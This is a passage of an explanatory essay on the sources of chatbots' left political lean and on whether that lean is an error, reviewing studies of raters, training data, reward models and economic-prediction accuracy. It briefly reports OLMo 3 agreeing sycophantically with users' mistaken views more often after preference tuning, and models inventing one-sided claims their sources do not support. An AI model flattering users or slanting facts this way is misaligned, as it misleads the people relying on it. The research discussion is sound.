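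In a dataset with 100 raters, the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Random answers could explain part of this, because they average near the middle of the scale and so lower the scores of very harmful prompts.

Raters' ideology and demographic traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. A company that drops unreliable raters as a routine quality check could therefore make its ratings stricter about harm without favoring either party. Users might still see the resulting refusals as political. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train models on the filtered ratings, so we don't know how much a finished chatbot would change.

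### The missing evidence from companies

These experiments show that raters' politics can change a model's political leanings, but none of the studies observed a leading company's raters, so they don't establish whether this happened with ChatGPT, Claude or any other leading chatbot. Törnberg and colleagues describe their work as a test of a mechanism and say that measuring it in practice would require evidence from real feedback systems.

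The size of any real-world effect would depend on how one-sided the raters are, how many political answers they see, what they are instructed to reward, and how heavily the company tunes on their choices. With simulated raters, the difference in the same Qwen model was 41% or 3% when only the strength of the tuning changed. Companies keep most of these facts private, so we can't say how large the effect would be in a commercial chatbot.

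A company could answer much of the question itself. It could recruit one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative panel, have both rate the same answers under its current guidelines, and tune a separate copy of the same model on each panel's ratings. To measure how much such copies differ by chance, it would also need to tune a second pair on ratings from two panels similar to each other. If the first pair differed no more than the second, the company could rule out its raters' personal politics as a major cause of the model's political leaning, though its guidelines and training text could still be causes.

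## How much of the lean exists before any rating

A chatbot may already lean left before anyone rates its replies, because of its training text and example answers. To test this, researchers have compared models before and after tuning, and some have examined the training data.

### Why suspicion fell on the raters

Early comparisons pointed to human feedback. In 2022 Perez and colleagues put contentious questions, which language models had written, to other language models. They found left-wing views on subjects such as gun rights, often in models tuned on human feedback, according to a summary by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*

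Santurkar and colleagues then made a more systematic comparison. They built OpinionQA, the set of Pew survey questions that later experiments on raters also used, and put its 1,498 questions to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. For each question they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their similarity score for one question is:

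similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers, which usually run in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". The distance is the smallest total movement along that scale needed to turn one set of answers into the other. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The table shows average scores for two base models and two tuned ones.

| Group | OpenAI base (davinci) | OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base (j1-grande) | AI21 tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
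|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

Both base models matched moderates best. OpenAI's tuned model matched every group worse than its base model did, but the drop was about twice as large for very conservative people as for very liberal ones. AI21's tuned model still matched moderates best, but it moved slightly toward liberals relative to conservatives, by 0.022 compared with 0.037 for OpenAI's.

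The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that these people resembled the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. They warned against concluding that the models had copied the contractors' opinions, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models.

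The tuned model was also far more certain than people are. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and its answers approved of Joe Biden at a rate that no real group of Democrats would match. We would expect this if tuning turns a majority preference into a near-certainty. On religion, though, the same model's answers were closest to those of conservatives.

These results made it reasonable to suspect the raters, but they don't separate the effect of ratings from that of example answers, because developers had tuned some of the "human feedback" models with supervised examples. Santurkar and colleagues also had to classify the models from incomplete public descriptions, and j1-grande may already have had some tuning.

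### Why base models look neutral

Rozado made a similar comparison with political quizzes. He gave 11 tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. On the Political Compass, the chat models averaged −3.7 on the economic scale, well to the left, and −4.2 on the social scale, well to the libertarian side. Ten of the 11 tests placed most chat models left of center, while the Nolan Test classified most of them as centrist. The base models scored close to the center.

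A simulated test-taker that picked answers at random also scored close to the center. In Rozado's tests, base models failed to give a valid answer 42% of the time, compared with 11% for chat models, even though he added phrases such as "I select the answer:" to the prompts. When he checked the software that sorted replies into answers, he agreed with it on 93% of the chat models' replies but only 56% of the base models'.

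An invented example shows how this can hide a lean. Suppose only a quarter of a base model's replies are meaningful, and 80% of those are left-wing. The other replies are random choices between two options. Overall, the model will pick the left-wing answer 57.5% of the time, which looks nearly neutral. If tuning only taught it to answer questions properly, the figure would rise to 80% without any change in its politics.

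Random guessing can also produce a high similarity score. On a question with two answers, a model that guesses at random gets a perfect 1 against a group that splits 50 to 50, but only 0.6 against one that splits 90 to 10. Moderates presumably give more mixed answers than committed partisans, so a confused base model may resemble them for that reason alone.

Rozado called his base-model results inconclusive. He thought the lean might come from the training text and become visible only after tuning, even if the tuning was politically neutral. He also suggested that instructions to raters or general cultural norms might produce it unintentionally. Developers might also have copied ChatGPT's lean by training their models on its answers, although he doubted that this could explain all 24 models.

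### Political documents in the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by examining the data the models learned from. Their 2026 revision covers three openly documented model families: Falcon 2, Pythia and OLMo 3, which comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. The three families' pretraining collections don't overlap, so a shared source can't explain a tilt in all of them.

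The researchers drew random samples from each collection, except for OLMo 3's preference data, which they processed in full. They excluded code and mathematics from the pretraining data, and removed non-English text. Two language models then labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Data | Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
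| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | OLMo 3, supervised examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | OLMo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Every collection contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The Pile, released in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, had the largest imbalance of the four pretraining collections, so chatbots' own writing can't have caused that imbalance. These results support Rozado's and Musk's explanation that a model trained on available text starts with more left-wing material.

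The supervised examples were much more one-sided, though a smaller share of them were political. They total only about 3 gigabytes, compared with 4 terabytes for Dolma 3. But late training can change a model's behavior more than the amount of data would suggest, as it did with InstructGPT, so these examples may matter a good deal.

The labels are imperfect. On news articles that people had already labeled, the two models found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so Ceron and colleagues think they may have underestimated the amount of left-leaning text. The ratios for the last two collections are less certain because the researchers tested the labeling on news and web pages, not on conversations with an assistant.

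Ceron and colleagues also ran a check that didn't rely on models to label documents as left or right. In the three collections that record web addresses, they looked for documents from 94 popular American news sites, whose leanings they took from human ratings of the sites' articles. Left-leaning sites supplied 80% to 86% of the matching documents. This is weaker support than it seems, because 79% of the sites (74 of 94) counted as left-leaning.

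Some of the imbalance in the supervised examples may come from safety training. Common topics among the political examples had key words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respectful", which sound like replies to offensive requests. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists about 110,000 prompts from safety datasets among 2.15 million supervised examples. That 5% share is about twice the share that Ceron and colleagues labeled as political. If a polite refusal to repeat a stereotype counts as left-leaning, a developer could tilt the examples without intending to take a political side. Nobody has counted how many of the left-leaning examples are such refusals.

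### The OLMo 3 base model already points left

Ceron and colleagues next compared the opinions in the training data with the models' own. They used 239 statements from voting-advice sites in seven European countries, covering eight policy issues. One statement proposed free childcare for at least three days a week. They asked each model about every statement 2,160 times, varying the wording and instructions, and scored the model on each issue from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favor). They scored the training data by subtracting the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then dividing by the total of the two.

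The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its tuned versions. It favored a larger welfare state, environmental protection, international cooperation and minority rights, and opposed free-market economics, limits on immigration and cuts in public spending. Its position on law and order was weak. The base model's positions were weaker than the tuned versions', and on two of the eight issues they were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

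This is the best evidence against the idea that raters create a lean from nothing. But it comes from only one model family, because Falcon 2 and Pythia didn't have suitable tuned versions and data to compare. Pythia's base model was also less clearly left-wing and slightly favored limits on immigration.

The models' opinions closely tracked those in their data. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's scores rise and fall across the eight issues exactly in proportion to its data's scores.

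| Model | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 |
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Supervised examples | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | Preference data | 0.93 |
| OLMo 3, final version | Preference data | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 |

The average is 0.88, but five of the seven comparisons involve OLMo 3, and each comparison uses only eight points. The Pythia result was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

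A high correlation doesn't show that a particular collection caused a model's opinions. The four pretraining collections are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably match text it had never trained on almost as well as its own training data. Ceron and colleagues say their results don't establish what would happen if someone changed the data.

Correlation also doesn't measure the strength of a lean. If a base model scores 0.1 on welfare, 0.2 on the environment and −0.1 on free markets, and scores 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4 after tuning, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, although the tuned model's opinions are four times as strong. Ceron and colleagues argue that the match between data and model is mostly in place before tuning, since the correlation rises only from 0.91 to 0.96. That may be true of the lean's direction, but most of its strength could still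 come from tuning. The supervised examples expressed significantly stronger positions than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, and the preference data did so on three.

The record of OLMo 3's training also has a gap, because Ceron and colleagues did not examine about 2.3 million training examples with written-out reasoning. The developers started supervised fine-tuning for the chat version from a model already trained on those examples, rather than from the base model.

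### No people ranked OLMo 3's answers

Ceron and colleagues describe the preference stage as learning "human preferences". But *Olmo 3* describes no people ranking answers for the chat model's preference data. Models wrote the answers, and either a fixed rule or another model chose between them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the data down as follows:

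- In 125,000 pairs, a rule always preferred the answer from a large Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, over the answer from a small one with 0.6 billion.
- In another 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from a pool written by 23 open models.
- The last 10,000 pairs came from longer conversations. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers again paired a stronger model with a weaker one, either the same two Qwen models or GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

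No panel of progressive contractors marked down conservative answers, but people influenced the result in other ways. Real users wrote many of the prompts, and the developers tried candidate models with informal "vibe tests" before choosing one. The developers also filtered out training examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", so they made at least one political judgement about the data.

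The Qwen rule always prefers the larger model's answer, whatever the answer says, but it could still affect a model's politics. Debevc and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma and Qwen models scored near the center, while most of the larger ones leaned left, so the rule could favor left-leaning answers without anyone judging them. A similar effect appeared with sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with users' mistaken or doubtful views. OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after preference tuning, and the pairs made by the rule raised it more than the pairs judged by GPT did.

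The left-leaning documents in the preference data do not prove that the rankings favored the left. If the preferred and rejected answers lean left to the same degree, the pair doesn't push the model either way. Ceron and colleagues don't report whether the preferred answers leaned further left than the rejected ones.

Human raters may still have influenced OLMo 3 indirectly. Its developers replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in the supervised examples with new ones from GPT-4.1, and also used GPT-4.1 as a judge. OpenAI had already tuned that model, so any opinions it had picked up from OpenAI's raters or guidelines could have passed into OLMo 3. Rozado suspected this route. It can't explain the lean in older text such as The Pile, but it does make the effects of examples and ratings harder to separate in a model built today.

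### Reward models start with values of their own

Even when people rate the answers, the reward model that learns from their ratings usually starts as an existing language model. Christian and colleagues tested whether that starting point affects the values the reward model rewards.

Researchers asked ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because each answer was a single word or word fragment, they could score every possible answer in the models' vocabularies. Gemma-based models tended to give high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", which psychologists call communion. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual goals and achievement, such as "freedom", which psychologists call agency. On average, five of a Gemma-based model's ten highest-scoring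 answers were communion words and none were agency words.

These are psychological values, not party positions. Liberals and conservatives both praise freedom and love, so we can't tell from this result whether Llama or Gemma leans further left.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying models before any tuning. They then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma using the same ratings and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training. The Gemma-based model came to give higher scores to words like "choice", and the Llama-based one to words like "families". But the gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through and never closed.

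The difference between Llama and Gemma shrank with more ratings and had largely gone by about 100,000 comparisons, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Those researchers used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

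Christian and colleagues built the new reward models from models that Meta and Google had already tuned to follow instructions, so what they inherited could include the effects of earlier examples and ratings. But the untuned versions differ in the same way, which suggests that the difference originally came from pretraining.

If political values behave the same way, the starting model would influence a chatbot both by determining how likely each answer is before preference tuning and by affecting the scores that guide the tuning. This could help explain why openly released reward models scored left-wing statements above right-wing ones, but nobody has repeated the experiment with political statements. The experiment also suggests that raters have a limited influence, since their choices pulled the two reward models closer together.

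### Which Americans reward models resemble

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used 493 questions from OpinionQA to compare seven openly available reward models with American survey respondents. The reward models scored each possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages that could be compared with the public's answers.

The best-matched groups included people who named a party other than the main two, people with incomes under $30,000, people with less formal education, and Southerners. Very liberal people were among the worst matched, below very conservative people. Liberals also ranked below conservatives, but Democrats ranked slightly above Republicans. The order of the groups was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

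If raters had made these reward models consistently progressive, we would expect liberals to rank near the top. But the result doesn't show that the models are conservative either. A reward model with only slight preferences among the answers would produce an even spread of percentages, much like a group whose members disagree with each other. Extreme partisans on both sides would then match badly, as they did here. The ranking also covers personal relationships and science as well as politics, so it isn't directly comparable with tests of left-wing and right-wing statements. These models are also different from the private ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

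### Training on Wikipedia or Grokipedia

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, trained two copies of a Qwen3 model, changing only the text. One copy was trained on the Wikipedia versions of 52,304 political articles, and the other on the versions of the same articles in xAI's Grokipedia. Neither copy received any ratings during this training.

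The researchers then had simulated users argue with each copy over five turns about statements from the Political Compass. They recorded how often the model accepted or extended the user's argument. Left-wing and right-wing users defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, a far-left user and a far-right user might both reject the idea that companies exist only to make profits, the first because it leads companies to exploit workers and the second because it harms national industry.

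The main experiments covered four models without the extra training. These models accepted left-wing users' arguments more often, by 13.6 percentage points after adjustment. This held even when the user was defending a conservative position. By the last turn, the models had accepted 37% of left-wing users' arguments for such positions and 11% of far-right users'.

The encyclopedia used for training made a large difference. A positive figure in the table means the model accepted more arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones.

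| Model | Trained on Wikipedia | Trained on Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.1 points | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.6 points | +0.1 points |

Text alone can therefore remove a political preference from a model's responses, at least by this measure. Elbouanani and colleagues measured the model's openness to users' arguments but did not show that its own positions on taxes or immigration changed by a similar amount.

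The effect may have been larger because the encyclopedia articles came last, after Alibaba had tuned these Qwen models as assistants. The same articles might have had much less influence among the trillions of words in pretraining. Grokipedia was also written by a tuned chatbot, so its articles may reflect values from xAI's examples, ratings or instructions as well as from its sources.

### Text, examples and ratings

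The best-supported view is that pretraining text gives many models an initial lean to the left. The text used to train three separate model families contains more left-leaning than right-leaning material, and OLMo 3 already favored mostly left-wing policies before tuning. Training a model on different text can also change its political responses without any ratings.

Example answers probably strengthen the lean. They are the most one-sided data that Ceron and colleagues found, and Rozado was able to move models left or right by fine-tuning them on political examples. But nobody has retrained OLMo 3 on balanced examples, so the size of the effect is unknown.

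Human ratings can also shift a model's politics, as the experiments with Democratic and Republican raters showed. But a model can lean left without people ranking its answers, as OLMo 3 does. The answers of OpenAI's early models moved toward those of liberals between pretraining and release, and the examples, the ratings or both could have caused the shift. Raters alone therefore probably don't explain chatbots' ideology in general, though they could still explain much of it at a particular company.

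Nobody can yet say what percentage of the lean comes from each of the three causes. In principle, the tuning formula allows a rough split between the ratings and everything before them, because the logarithm of the final odds equals the logarithm of the starting odds plus β times the reward gap. Suppose a model gives a left-wing answer 60% of the time before preference tuning and 90% afterward. Its odds rise from 1.5 to 9. On the logarithmic scale, the starting model accounts for about 18% of the final lean and preference tuning for 82%. If the model had instead started at 80% and still ended at 90%, the starting model's share would be 63%.

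That calculation would still overstate the effect of the ratings if the reward model had inherited some of its preferences from pretraining. It also requires a reliable starting figure, which is hard to get because base models give incoherent answers. OLMo 3 offers a practical way around both problems because its developers published the data and the intermediate versions. Researchers could balance the political content of one stage at a time, repeat the later training, and see how much of the lean disappears.

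## Whether a left lean is an error

Knowing the cause of a chatbot's left lean doesn't settle whether it is a fault. Critics such as Musk call it a distortion. Others argue that training a model to be accurate makes it lean left, because the right rejects more of what experts accept. Some say training it to avoid harm has the same effect, because avoiding harm is a left-wing priority. If either argument is right, removing the lean could make a chatbot less accurate or more harmful.

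### Reward models trained only on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested whether a reward model would still lean left if it learned only to tell true statements from false ones. They had already found a left lean in reward models trained on people's preferences.

The researchers took Pythia base models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each size separately on four sets of facts and falsehoods:

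- FEVER, which has facts from Wikipedia about people, films and other subjects
- SciQ, which has science questions
- TruthfulQA, which has questions designed to draw false answers out of models
- about 4,000 simple statements that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote, such as the true one that the British Museum is in London

The resulting reward models scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. In one pair, the left-wing statement is that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-wing one is that employers should decide. Left-wing statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training data. Larger models usually leaned further left.

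The researchers also estimated how the gap varied by topic. For ordinary reward models, right-wing statements start 0.516 points behind left-wing ones, and each topic then has its own adjustment. The adjustment for taxation is +0.641, so the gap on taxation is:

−0.516 + 0.641 = +0.125

The positive result means right-wing statements about taxes scored slightly higher, though judging by the published standard errors, a gap this small could be due to chance. The table gives the same calculation for other topics. The two columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

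| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Reward models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Labor unions | −0.669 | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.538 | −0.124 |
| Death penalty | −0.483 | +0.151 |
| Immigration | −0.349 | −0.101 |
| Taxation | +0.125 | +0.031 |

Accuracy doesn't easily explain the second column. If learning facts made a model lean left by leading it to favor scientific consensus, the gap should be widest on climate change. But the gap on labor unions is more than three times as wide, and the models favored the right-wing side on the death penalty, even though facts about the British Museum or Usain Bolt have no bearing on either issue.

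Fulay and colleagues checked two other explanations for the lean. One was that the factual datasets contained political material. They searched the datasets by keyword, read the matches, and found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. They removed this content before training, so it can't have caused the lean.

The other explanation was writing style. If false statements and right-wing statements both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. The researchers trained a simpler model that looked only at sequences of up to three words. On the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, the simpler model's lean resembled that of the reward models, so style may explain that result. On the other three sets, there was no clear relationship between the two.

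The political statements are a weakness because GPT-3.5 wrote them. In one pair, the left-wing statement says that public transportation should be affordable to reduce traffic and pollution. The right-wing one says that investment in it should be minimized and that people should rely on private vehicles. Only the left-wing statement gives a reason, and few conservatives would put the right-wing position so bluntly. When the researchers had a small language model classify the statements, its average confidence was 65% that the right-wing ones were conservative and 81% that the left-wing ones were liberal. A reward model might therefore score the left-wing statements higher partly because they are better written.

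A more basic problem is that most of these statements are about what the government should do, so no encyclopedia can confirm or refute them. A reward model that had learned only to reward truth should not prefer either side's statements. The preference for left-leaning ones is a side effect of training and doesn't show that left-wing policies are correct. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not involved in the study, suggested in MIT News that language models learn "entangled" representations, so training for one purpose can bring out biases that nobody intended. This fits the finding that reward models inherit values from the base models they are built on.

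A useful control would be to train the same Pythia models on a task unrelated to truth, such as telling long sentences from short ones. If they still preferred left-wing statements, training on facts would not be the cause of the lean. Fulay and colleagues leave the comparison with other training goals to future research.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) ran the closest later test in *Persona Perspectives*. Using only uncontroversial facts, they trained classifiers to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a statement was true. They then applied the classifiers to claims about disputed topics such as climate change and election integrity. When the model had no special instructions, the classifiers classified most liberal claims as true.

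The researchers then told the model, Llama 3.1 8B, to respond as a conservative Republican. The same classifiers now rated the typical liberal claim as more likely false than true, although they still judged ordinary facts well. They also still rated many conservative claims as false, and the model rarely denied climate change even in this role. So the lean in these "truth" ratings depends partly on the outlook the model adopts, and its default outlook is closer to a liberal's. A model playing a conservative may only be tracking what a conservative would believe, so the experiment can't show which of the disputed claims are true.

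### Mistakes that lean left

A better way to test whether a lean is an error is to ask questions with known answers and see which way the mistakes go. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, did this with results from leading economics and finance journals. They looked for cases where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different effects. For example, supporters of intervention might expect a higher minimum wage not to reduce employment, while supporters of free markets might expect employers to hire less.

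In 878 cases, the published result matched what either interventionists (507) or free-market supporters (371) would expect. The researchers gave 20 models the context of each study and asked them to predict the effect. On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the evidence favored intervention and 59.8% of the time when it favored markets. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the evidence favored intervention, and the gap barely shrank when the researchers matched the questions for difficulty.

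The gap was widest on healthcare, at 20 points, and nearly absent on trade. Two Qwen models already had the gap before tuning, and it grew afterward, in one of them from about 10 points to 20.

Some of this may be sensible guessing. If 58% of published results favor intervention, a model should predict that result when the answer is uncertain, which will make it less accurate on the other 42%. The models' predictions closely matched the overall split. But users who ask about the free-market cases still get more wrong answers, and will probably take them for a summary of the evidence. Lee and colleagues add that journals may publish some kinds of results more readily than others, so the 58% may not reflect how often intervention works.

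The newest models in the test had little or no gap. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate, was right 82.6% of the time when the evidence favored intervention and 83.0% when it favored markets. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the free-market cases. This is good evidence that the earlier lean included mistakes and that a model doesn't have to favor the left to be accurate about economics.

Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, studied a different kind of mistake, in which a model makes claims that its source doesn't support. They asked four small or older models to answer questions about 21,727 American news articles using only the article. A classifier then labeled the unsupported sentences left-wing or right-wing. It labeled 67.5% of them left-wing overall, and 63.2% when the article came from a right-leaning source.

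If the lean came only from factual accuracy, we wouldn't expect it in invented material. But the classifier had to label every sentence left or right, even neutral ones, and it was only moderately accurate. If it tended to label neutral sentences left, that alone could have produced much of this result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that the classifier was more accurate for one side than the other.

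### The argument that the lean is inevitable

Hagendorff, in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, goes further than saying that the lean is harmless. Hagendorff, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, argues that nobody can remove it without making models worse. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless.
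2. Being honest means following the best evidence and expert consensus, which people on the right reject more often, for example on climate change and vaccines.
3. Being harmless means avoiding such things as hate speech, harassment and exclusion, and these are progressive priorities.
4. A model that is honest and harmless must therefore lean left.
5. Anyone who tries to remove the lean is working against honesty and harmlessness.

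The step about honesty has some support. X's Community Notes flags a post as misleading only when users with diverse views agree. According to *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, it flagged 131% more posts by Republicans than by Democrats. *@Grok Is This True?*, an analysis of 1.67 million fact-checking requests, found that even Grok rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. An accurate chatbot that corrects false claims on X would therefore correct Republicans more often and might look biased.

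But we can learn little about the minimum wage or healthcare from what people post on X. In Lee and colleagues' economic cases, the evidence favored the free-market side 42% of the time, so an honest model should often give an answer that conservatives like. Hagendorff also cites Fulay and colleagues' experiment as evidence that truthfulness increases the lean, and suggests this is likely because of respect for scientific consensus. The wide gap on labor unions and the narrow one on climate change are evidence against that explanation.

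The step about harm is weaker, because conservatives want to prevent harm too. One of the right-wing statements GPT-3.5 wrote for Fulay and colleagues was that abortion takes a human life and should be illegal. Someone who accepts that will regard abortion as a far worse harm than an insult. Supporters of tougher policing worry about harm to victims of crime, and opponents of a higher minimum wage worry about people losing their jobs. The two sides disagree about who can be harmed, which harms are worst, and what causes them. A rule to avoid harm leads to left-wing answers only if someone has already answered those questions in a left-wing way.

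Hagendorff tries to settle them with research linking left-wing governments to less inequality, lower military spending and better public health. Some of these links are only correlations, and a conservative might not count lower military spending as a benefit. The research also concerns harm from government policy, whereas developers mostly train a chatbot to avoid doing harm through its own answers, for instance by helping someone build a weapon. A chatbot can avoid that kind of harm without taking a position on the defense budget.

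Luca Rettenberger, who found that models agreed most with Germany's left-wing parties, told Communications of the ACM that developers usually train models to be as uncontroversial as possible, and that right-wing views are often more contentious. If so, the lean reflects what tends to cause offense, which varies from place to place and isn't a reliable guide to what is true or harmful.

Hagendorff also assumes that the lean mostly arises during tuning. But OLMo 3 already leaned left as a base model, so the goals of tuning can't be the whole cause.

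### The conservative reply

Conservatives can accept that models should be honest and harmless and still object to how developers apply those words. Their strongest reply is that someone has to choose which facts to include, which experts to trust and which harms to count. A model's statements about immigration may all be true and still mislead if they always include what immigrants contribute and never what a particular town spends on schools and housing. Rozado's explanation in City Journal fits this reply. He attributes the lean to models absorbing their sources' perspectives, even if nobody intends it.

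Even fact-checking involves choices. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) examined statements rated by American fact-checkers and found that those rated false were 88% more likely to mention Democrats than those rated true. The study recorded who a statement was about, not who made it, so many of the false statements may have been attacks on Democrats. Either way, a model trained on this collection to identify false claims would learn from an uneven sample of political claims.

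Choosing experts raises the same difficulty. If a profession leans left, its members may study some questions more than others, and a model that defers to them will have more information about the harms of pollution, say, than about the harms of regulation. This matters most where there is little evidence, because the experts' assumptions then influence the answer more.

The list of values is selective too. Hagendorff concedes that the usual tuning goals emphasize harm and fairness and leave out or play down loyalty, authority, tradition, sanctity and free speech. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job across the country while their parents are in poor health. A model that considers only harm and fairness might discuss the parents' care and the user's career without mentioning family duty, which many conservatives, and plenty of other people, would consider most important.

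Liberty can also conflict with avoiding harm. A rule against offensive language protects people from insult, but it restricts what others can say or ask for. Someone who puts free speech first will see a chatbot's refusal as a harm in itself.

This reply shows that the lean is avoidable, because a developer can change the list. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to respect traditional values alongside progressive ones. But the reply doesn't show that any particular answer is wrong. A fact remains true even if a biased person selected it, and a critic who says the experts are mistaken still needs better evidence. Community Notes also partly avoids the objection because its verdicts require agreement among people with different views, though users still choose which posts to examine.

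### Factual, value and mixed questions

Whether a lean is an error, and what correcting it would mean, depends on the political question. Much of this dispute comes from treating all such questions alike.

| Type of question | Example | When a left-leaning answer is an error | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, but politically charged | Is climate change making extreme weather more common? | When the evidence contradicts it | Follow the evidence, whichever side it favors |
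| Value | Is the death penalty just? | Never a factual error, but it can break a promise of neutrality | Present the main positions fairly, or declare an outlook |
| Mixed | Should the government raise the minimum wage? | When it gets an effect wrong or omits an important one | Correct the facts and leave the trade-off to the user |

On factual questions, the politically centrist answer is not necessarily correct. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) asked models whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense, and classified "yes" as liberal and "no" as conservative. The evidence supports "yes" for heat waves and heavy rain and is less clear for tornadoes. A model that gives this answer will score as liberal, and moving it toward the center would make it less accurate. The federal truth-seeking principle makes the most sense for questions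 like this. Testers should look for bias as Lee and colleagues did, by checking whether a model makes more mistakes when the truth favors one side.

Value questions have no factually correct answers. Kozlowski and colleagues found that their classifiers mostly rated conservative moral positions unacceptable when Llama played a liberal and acceptable when it played a conservative. Neither rating is a factual error, so a left lean on these questions is a fault only by some other standard, such as fairness to users or a company's own claim to be neutral. People can reasonably disagree about which standard to use.

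*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes one such standard, that people on both sides of an issue should approve of the answer. GPT's default answers had an average approval score of 0.72 on the liberal side and 0.60 on the conservative side. Grok was closer to liberals on abortion and affirmative action but closer to conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy, which an average across issues would hide. Approval would be a poor standard for factual questions, though, because people on both sides may approve of a false answer.

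Slant is hardest to correct on mixed questions, because an answer can be slanted even when every statement in it is accurate. Suppose that in one town a higher minimum wage would raise pay for 98 workers, and two others would lose their jobs. A chatbot could truthfully report only the raises, or only the lost jobs. To correct the slant, it should report both effects and let the user decide whether the raises are worth the job losses. Making its conclusion more moderate wouldn't help a user who still knows about only one of the effects.

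People may also disagree about which type a question belongs to. Some opponents of abortion say it is simply a fact that abortion ends a human life. Biology can establish that an embryo is alive and human, but not whether it has the same right to life as an adult, so the question is mixed. A chatbot that treats the question purely as a matter of a woman's choice, or purely as a matter of biology, has already answered the part about values.

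A single topic, such as climate change, can raise all three types of question. Whether human activity has caused most of the recent warming is a factual question. How much people alive today owe to future generations is a question of value. Whether to tax carbon depends on the answers to both, and on what the tax would cost and achieve. A company that treated every climate question as settled science would be presenting its answer on a carbon tax as a scientific finding.

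## Whether the alternatives avoid choosing values

When a political question depends on values, somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer. Critics of raters object to the people who decide now. Under the alternatives, someone else decides, such as the owner of a conservative chatbot, a church, or the officials and staff who define neutrality. A skeptic can reply that this changes who chooses the values but doesn't avoid the choice. Neutral models would be an exception only if neutrality didn't itself require choosing values.

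### Rawls and Raz on neutrality

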